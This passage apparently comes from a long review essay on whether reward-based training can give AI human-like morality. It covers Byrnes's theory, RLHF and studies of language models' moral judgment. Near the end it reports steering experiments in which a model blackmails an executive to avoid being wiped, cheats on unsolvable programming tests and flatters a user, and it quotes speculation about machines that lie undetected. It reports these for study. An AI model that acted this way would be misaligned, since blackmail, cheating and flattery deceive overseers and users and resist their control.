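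Good conduct might also depend on a balance of power. Byrnes presents this worry as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own experience that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. Suppose an agent gains 2 points of reward from a lie but loses 100 through shame if caught. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected loss is 5, so the agent tells the truth. At 1%, the expected loss is 1, so it lies. A machine far more intelligent than people could devise lies with almost no chance of discovery. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

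The optimist replies that shame at being caught is not the main motive. Byrnes dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident he is right. He takes pride in being honest and correct. If lying also loses the agent 3 points of reward from private pride, it will tell the truth even when it cannot be caught. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't brainwash a cartoon character into liking them.

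The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, because people behave strangely in isolation and many behave badly with unchecked power. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that even if people need such contact, programmers might be able to remove the need from a machine.

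Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He thinks rewarding a machine with one person's approval would probably teach it to seem honest, because that is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to start with something the machine enjoys for its own sake. Someone who loves wine tends to admire wine experts, and may then take pride in becoming one. Similarly, a machine that disliked confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in doing the same.

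Approval could restrain an agent that nobody can catch, but the optimist has not shown that it would. Byrnes's reports of his own feelings are weak evidence about people in general, let alone machines. Cushman's participants recoiled from hammering a plastic pipe that looked like a leg, which is better evidence that a reaction can persist when a person knows it is unnecessary. But that experiment was brief, and a powerful machine might have years to learn that its lies have no consequences.

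The third danger is that goals about outcomes could gradually undermine the virtues meant to restrain them. A machine that wanted to maximise pleasure and also respect social norms might slowly change the norms until they allowed its plan. The optimist thinks that a machine proud of respecting people would notice this and object. The optimist also argues that Sympathy Reward has no effect if it is extremely weak and overrides everything if it is extremely strong, so some strength in between must influence the machine without overriding its other motives.

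That argument is weaker than it looks, because changing a weight can move the best choice straight from one extreme to the other, as it did with flattery and blunt criticism. A machine might similarly switch from neglecting people's pleasure to forcing it on them, with no acceptable setting in between. Byrnes accepts that the argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting, but he thinks the problem may be solvable.

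### Other proposals inspired by the brain

Cameron Berg reached a similar plan by asking why so many proposals for safe AI rely on human judges. In one proposal, two AI systems debate and a person decides which one won. Berg argues that we trust the judge because of "prosocial brain algorithms", which we would not expect to find in a psychopath. Berg therefore proposes that researchers work out what these algorithms compute and build refined versions into machines.

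One objection to copying human morality is that it has many faults. Berg replies that people use the same morality to recognise those faults, and that this ability to criticise one's own values may be the most important part to copy. Byrnes's four rewards leave this ability mostly to later learning. Copying it would help a machine meet the test of whether it can correct its biases as people sometimes do. However, it is harder to specify than a response to distress, and Berg does not explain how it works.

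Berg also argues that greater intelligence need not make a prosocial agent dangerous, because more intelligent people are not noticeably less prosocial. Critics replied that the gap in intelligence between people and a superintelligence is far larger than the differences among people, and that people keep one another in check. One critic suggested training agents with very different amounts of computing power and seeing whether they stay prosocial. This would also be a useful test of Byrnes's plan.

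*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes a simpler mechanism. It holds that people constantly simulate those around them, and that doing what they expect others to want often feels good in itself, even when the others are strangers. If so, machines that became better at simulating people could also become better behaved. Byrnes's example of the soldier is a problem for this view, because people can simulate an enemy's wishes to frustrate them.

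Some roboticists also aim to build artificial empathy. A robot that had learned only to recognise and display emotions could read people well without caring about them. Designers might instead make a robot vulnerable, with states of its own to protect, hoping that it would come to share other people's distress. But a robot that avoids damage to itself does not yet have a reason to prevent damage to others. It would need a mechanism linking the two, which Byrnes's circuit is meant to provide.

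### Unknown circuits, missing childhoods and human cruelty

Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, agrees with Byrnes that some of the most relevant insights for AI alignment will come from how the brain's steering subsystem trains the learner. But Byrnes is least confident about the social part of his theory, which he calls oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has found the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. The theory is also hard to test through behaviour, because Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain both conformity and most rebellion, supposing that rebels want the approval of different people.

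A reward based on a mistaken theory of the brain could still work in a machine, even if people have nothing like it. But programmers would then lose the main advantage of copying people, which is that human experience shows roughly what to expect.

That experience comes from people, who have human bodies and grow up slowly among others. Byrnes accepts that the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine. He attributes much of the variation in people's personalities to their genes, citing studies of twins and other relatives. Even if he is right, such studies mostly compare people who had ordinary childhoods, so they can't show what the drives would do without one.

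Institutions may matter as well. *Alignment is social* describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Byrnes thinks institutions work only because nearly everyone is already motivated to follow and enforce norms. Both could be true, and a machine with human drives might still need something like courts and colleagues to keep it behaving well.

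Another serious problem is that people with normal social drives have kept slaves and committed massacres. Removing spite would not prevent all such harm, because Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to stop seeing their victims as people, and Approval Reward can make cruelty a source of pride in a group that admires it. Byrnes answers that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be able to as well. This shows that success is possible, but not that it is likely, particularly if one machine had far more power than any person has had.

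### Could learning from human data be enough?

Language models learn from an enormous record of how people talk and behave. Byrnes accepts that they pick up some of the effects of Approval Reward by imitating it, without anyone programming the drive. He predicts callousness in machines that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement, and he also predicts that these machines will overtake language models. The second prediction has become harder to defend as language models have improved.

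The two kinds of system are also becoming less distinct, because developers now train language models with more reinforcement learning. In a comment on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a reader suggested that such models might pursue goals single-mindedly but that those goals might still be human-like, because the models started by imitating humans. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* opens with the interviewer's surprise at how capable Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had become while remaining friendly. Byrnes replies to such evidence that the friendliness comes from imitation and that reinforcement learning could erode it.

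*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a safe machine may not need human-like motives, because its motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually faces. A machine that refused to deceive people for some unhuman reason would meet this standard. The standard is reasonable for safety, but such a machine would not approximate human moral cognition, because it would do the right thing for reasons that people don't have.

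## Language models trained on human text and then by reinforcement

Language models talk about morality more like people do than any other artificial system does, and they are trained partly by reinforcement. The reinforcement comes only after training on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it is hard to tell how much the reward contributes to the resemblance. This limits how well language models can serve as evidence that learning from reward can approximate moral cognition.

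### From predicting text to winning approval

In the first stage, called *pretraining*, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. For example, it should learn to expect "cry" after "He snatched her toy and she began to". Training corrects the model's prediction errors but doesn't reward it for anything it does. The model can still learn a good deal about people this way. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents how people feel will probably predict their words better.

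The second stage, *post-training*, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model usually learns to copy example answers first, and reinforcement comes afterwards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two replies to the same message. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

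−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here *r* is the score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a rater would choose the preferred reply.

Suppose someone has broken a flatmate's mug, the flatmate blames the cat, and the culprit asks what to do. One reply advises owning up and the other advises keeping quiet. The rater prefers owning up, but the reward model initially scores it lower:

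| Stage of training | Score for owning up | Score for keeping quiet | Predicted chance that the rater prefers owning up | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% | 1.31 |
| Late | 2 | 0 | 88% | 0.13 |

How strongly training pushes the two scores apart depends on the error in predicting the rater's choice, which is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 early on and 0.12 later. This is another form of prediction error. The language model then learns by reinforcement to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty from that score for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, much as the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus balanced winning against playing like a human.

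The rater may have preferred the first reply for its honesty, kindness or prose, but the loss reflects only which reply was chosen. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. If both replies recommended something cruel, the reward model would learn from the comparison which was less bad, but not that both were wrong.

Developers can also start from written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to compare replies, and its choices replace many human choices. People still have to write the list. *Governing AI through character* calls this "moral compression" because it reduces many conflicting moral views to a principle or score that developers can use to rank examples.

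### Where the moral knowledge comes from

Both training stages make it difficult to give the reward much credit. The text comes from people who have felt guilt, sympathy and outrage and written about them at length. A model may represent betrayal as painful because so many people have described it that way, without learning this through anything like the process they went through. In the second stage, the reward is a prediction of human approval. If the reward were 1 for whatever a decent person would do, the argument for reward learning would be trivial, and a reward model trained on the choices of reasonably decent raters comes close to that.

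A defender can reply that children also learn much of their morality from what people tell them, but a child who hears that hitting hurts has already felt pain. A good moral answer from a language model shows that imitation and reward together can produce such answers, but not that reward alone could.

Comparing models before and after post-training gives a rough idea of what each stage adds. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this with seven pairs of models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

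A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, along with a similar number of breaches of mere convention. To find a direction for care, they averaged the activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting ones:

v(care) = mean(care scenarios) − mean(contrasting scenarios)

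They then measured how far the activations for Reddit posts, which people had labelled by foundation, lay along these directions. Even in the models without post-training, the directions helped to pick out posts about all five foundations. The researchers report that a post about the relevant foundation outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time in every case (chance would give 50%), so some of the directions may be quite weak.

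Post-training altered this structure but did not create it. It made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model. The researchers also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of the foundation's direction steadily increased the model's endorsement of that foundation. This is good evidence that the models use these representations when they answer.

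Yu, Yi and colleagues also take the five directions as support for the theory that human morality has several foundations and not just a concern with harm. This argument is less convincing, because they sorted the scenarios into five groups before they looked for the directions. The models may also have learned the categories from the way people write about morality.

Sofroniew and colleagues found similar continuity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how strongly emotion concepts were active just before the model replied. The pattern before post-training correlated with the pattern afterwards at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. The two versions also had similar preferences among activities, except that the post-trained version ranked harmful and unsafe tasks lower. A moral reward should have its clearest effect on such tasks.

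Neither study separates reinforcement from the rest of post-training, so training on example answers may have caused some of the changes. Together, the studies suggest that models get most of their moral concepts from text, and that post-training mainly changes when and how strongly they use them. To find out what reward could do without those concepts, researchers would have to train a model on text that contained no moral knowledge, but little human writing seems to qualify.

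### How good are their moral judgments?

The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and invites doubters to try one. Results from controlled studies are more mixed.

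*Discerning What Matters* reports two experiments with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and members of the public each considered 12 cases. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. In each experiment, almost 600 raters compared pairs of answers. The researchers analysed the comparisons with the same formula as the preference loss, so a score 0.33 above the human score means a 58% chance that a rater prefers that answer to the human one.

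The first experiment used published cases that set out the relevant facts neatly, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. The second used new cases with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. These are the chances that raters would prefer a model's identification of the relevant features to a person's:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
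| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

The reversal suggests that a tidy case leaves the model with less moral reasoning to do. But the models may also have seen the published cases in pretraining, which would have helped them in the first experiment only. The researchers selected the best of several human answers to each case, so the models were held to a higher standard than the typical human answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which could mean either that ordinary people reason well or that the raters failed to recognise expert work. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

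Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested newer models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and were much more optimistic, although Lazar also worked on the earlier study. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas with checklists of the points that a good analysis should cover. Philosophers wrote the checklists, and an AI judge uses them to score the models' essays. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the models could identify more considerations than they put into their essays, so they asked the models to write checklists too. The judge then measured how much of the philosophers' checklists each model had covered in 100 cases:

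| Model | Score for essays | Score for checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

Even the small Llama model could list most of the relevant considerations, though it left many of them out of its essays. However, a checklist is easier to write than an essay in one respect, because it can include everything that might matter. More than twice as many points appeared only in the models' checklists as appeared only in the philosophers'. Most of the models' extra points were advice about how to reason, such as presenting the dilemma fairly, rather than new moral concerns.

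Zhu and Lazar then argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow, for example because they demanded two things at once. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but letting models loosen a test that models will take is risky. On the revised test, the very small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2, so the test may now be too easy to distinguish strong models from weak ones. No people wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

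Most other evaluations also use tidy cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 96% used fixed sets of cases, 75% compared the models' verdicts with reference answers, and fewer than half asked for a justification. Only one made models find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. Snoswell and colleagues also conclude that models understand morality far better than they act on it, and see this gap as an opportunity for further training.

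### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which May wrote with Haas and others, distinguishes moral *performance* (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral *competence* (giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations). It describes three challenges in testing for competence, which UAB Reporter summarises along with the proposed tests.

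The first is the facsimile problem. A model's training data probably includes the standard moral questions and commentary on them, so a good answer may be an imitation. Haas and colleagues propose new cases, designed so that a model cannot answer well just by predicting what people want to hear. One involves artificial insemination that creates a confusing family relationship. For example, if a man's father donates the sperm, the man becomes the half-brother of the child he is raising. A model that relied on familiar associations might condemn this as incest, although no relatives have had sex.

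Another challenge is that many considerations interact. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The proposed tests add or remove such details to check that only the relevant ones affect the answer. They also vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief open reply.

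The remaining challenge is moral pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so a single answer key would mark some reasonable answers wrong. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing this may require an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) varied relevant and irrelevant details in three dilemmas for AI agents. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer wants it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings at each of five levels of seriousness and ran every combination 100 times on nine models, most released in 2026.

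For eight of the nine models, rewording a dilemma without changing the stakes could change how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points, although such rewording should not affect the decision. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest difference was 99 points. The models also responded to details that should affect the decision. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade for a confused elderly customer 96% of the time when the extra cost was insignificant, but 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension.

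These results are strong evidence that the models' decisions do not depend only on morally relevant considerations. They are weaker evidence that the models differ from people, because nobody gave people the same dilemmas. Human moral judgments also shift with wording, and a model that accurately reproduced them should share some of that weakness. Still, it would be surprising if a paraphrase could reverse almost everyone's decision.

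In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices matched the reasons they gave. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. An AI judge sorted more than 600 answers into the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. These run from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through following social rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6.

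Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with typically about 20% of human answers. Stage 4 accounted for 10% of the models' answers and about half of human answers. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling". They take it as evidence for a broader hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", which holds that post-training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the thinking it is meant to express. In their view, this happens because training gives high rewards to talk of rights and universal principles whether or not the model has absorbed those principles.

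The study shows that the models do not explain themselves as most people do, but its evidence of a mismatch between their reasons and choices is weaker. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and two people at the same stage can disagree about stealing the drug, so it is unclear what makes a choice typical of stage 4. In most of the models, reasons and choices matched fairly well. The study had no group of models without post-training, and the kind of post-training had no significant overall effect on the stage. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the cause. Most of their models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for systems in late 2026.

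These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that each evaluation defines moral competence differently and so reaches a different conclusion. Recent models can list most of the considerations that philosophers think matter. There is much weaker evidence that models can find those considerations unaided in a messy situation, or that the considerations reliably determine what models do.

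### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

Some researchers examine a model's activations because its answers can't show whether it reached them in anything like the way a person would. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations across the stories about it and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as desperation or calm.

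The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activation changed with the dose even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The vectors also affect the model's preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points. On the usual scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, that increase would make it choose the higher-rated one about 77% of the time.

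The researchers then tested the vectors in situations with more at stake. In one, the model plays an office assistant that learns from company emails that an executive who is having an affair may be about to wipe it. The model resorted to blackmail 72% of the time when the researchers pushed its activations towards "desperate", and never when they pushed them towards "calm". In programming tasks that had no honest solution, pushing from one extreme of the "desperate" vector to the other raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one such case, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so it was a poor guide to what had influenced the model.

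Other vectors had less predictable effects. A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong one made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair as a threat. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. A push towards "loving" made it more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. For example, it encouraged one user's belief that their paintings predicted disasters, although an honest answer would have been kinder.

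Some of this resembles human psychology. People with blunted emotional reactions, for example, are more willing to endorse harm. But the resemblance doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. Human writing contains many desperate people who cheat and fearless people who ignore their conscience, and a model that learned to predict such characters could reproduce the pattern without having anything like an amygdala. The experiments do show that emotion concepts help cause the model's behaviour and are more than a style of speaking.

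These findings do not show that the model feels anything. The vectors respond to the emotions of any character, including the user, people in stories and the assistant. The researchers found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the assistant, although the model could track one by attending to earlier parts of the conversation. They also note that the same method could extract a vector for hunger or physical soreness. A hunger vector that made a model write about food would not show that the model needed to eat. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore speak of "functional emotions" and leave open whether a language model could have experiences.

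These representations also differ in how they relate to learning. In one programming task, activity along the "desperate" vector rose as the model's solutions failed and fell when a dishonest solution passed the tests. This looks a little like Broekens's theory, in which distress is a negative prediction error and relief follows when things improve. But a prediction error changes what a learner will do in future, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use. The vector influenced what the model did next in that task, but the model would start the next task with the same parameters.
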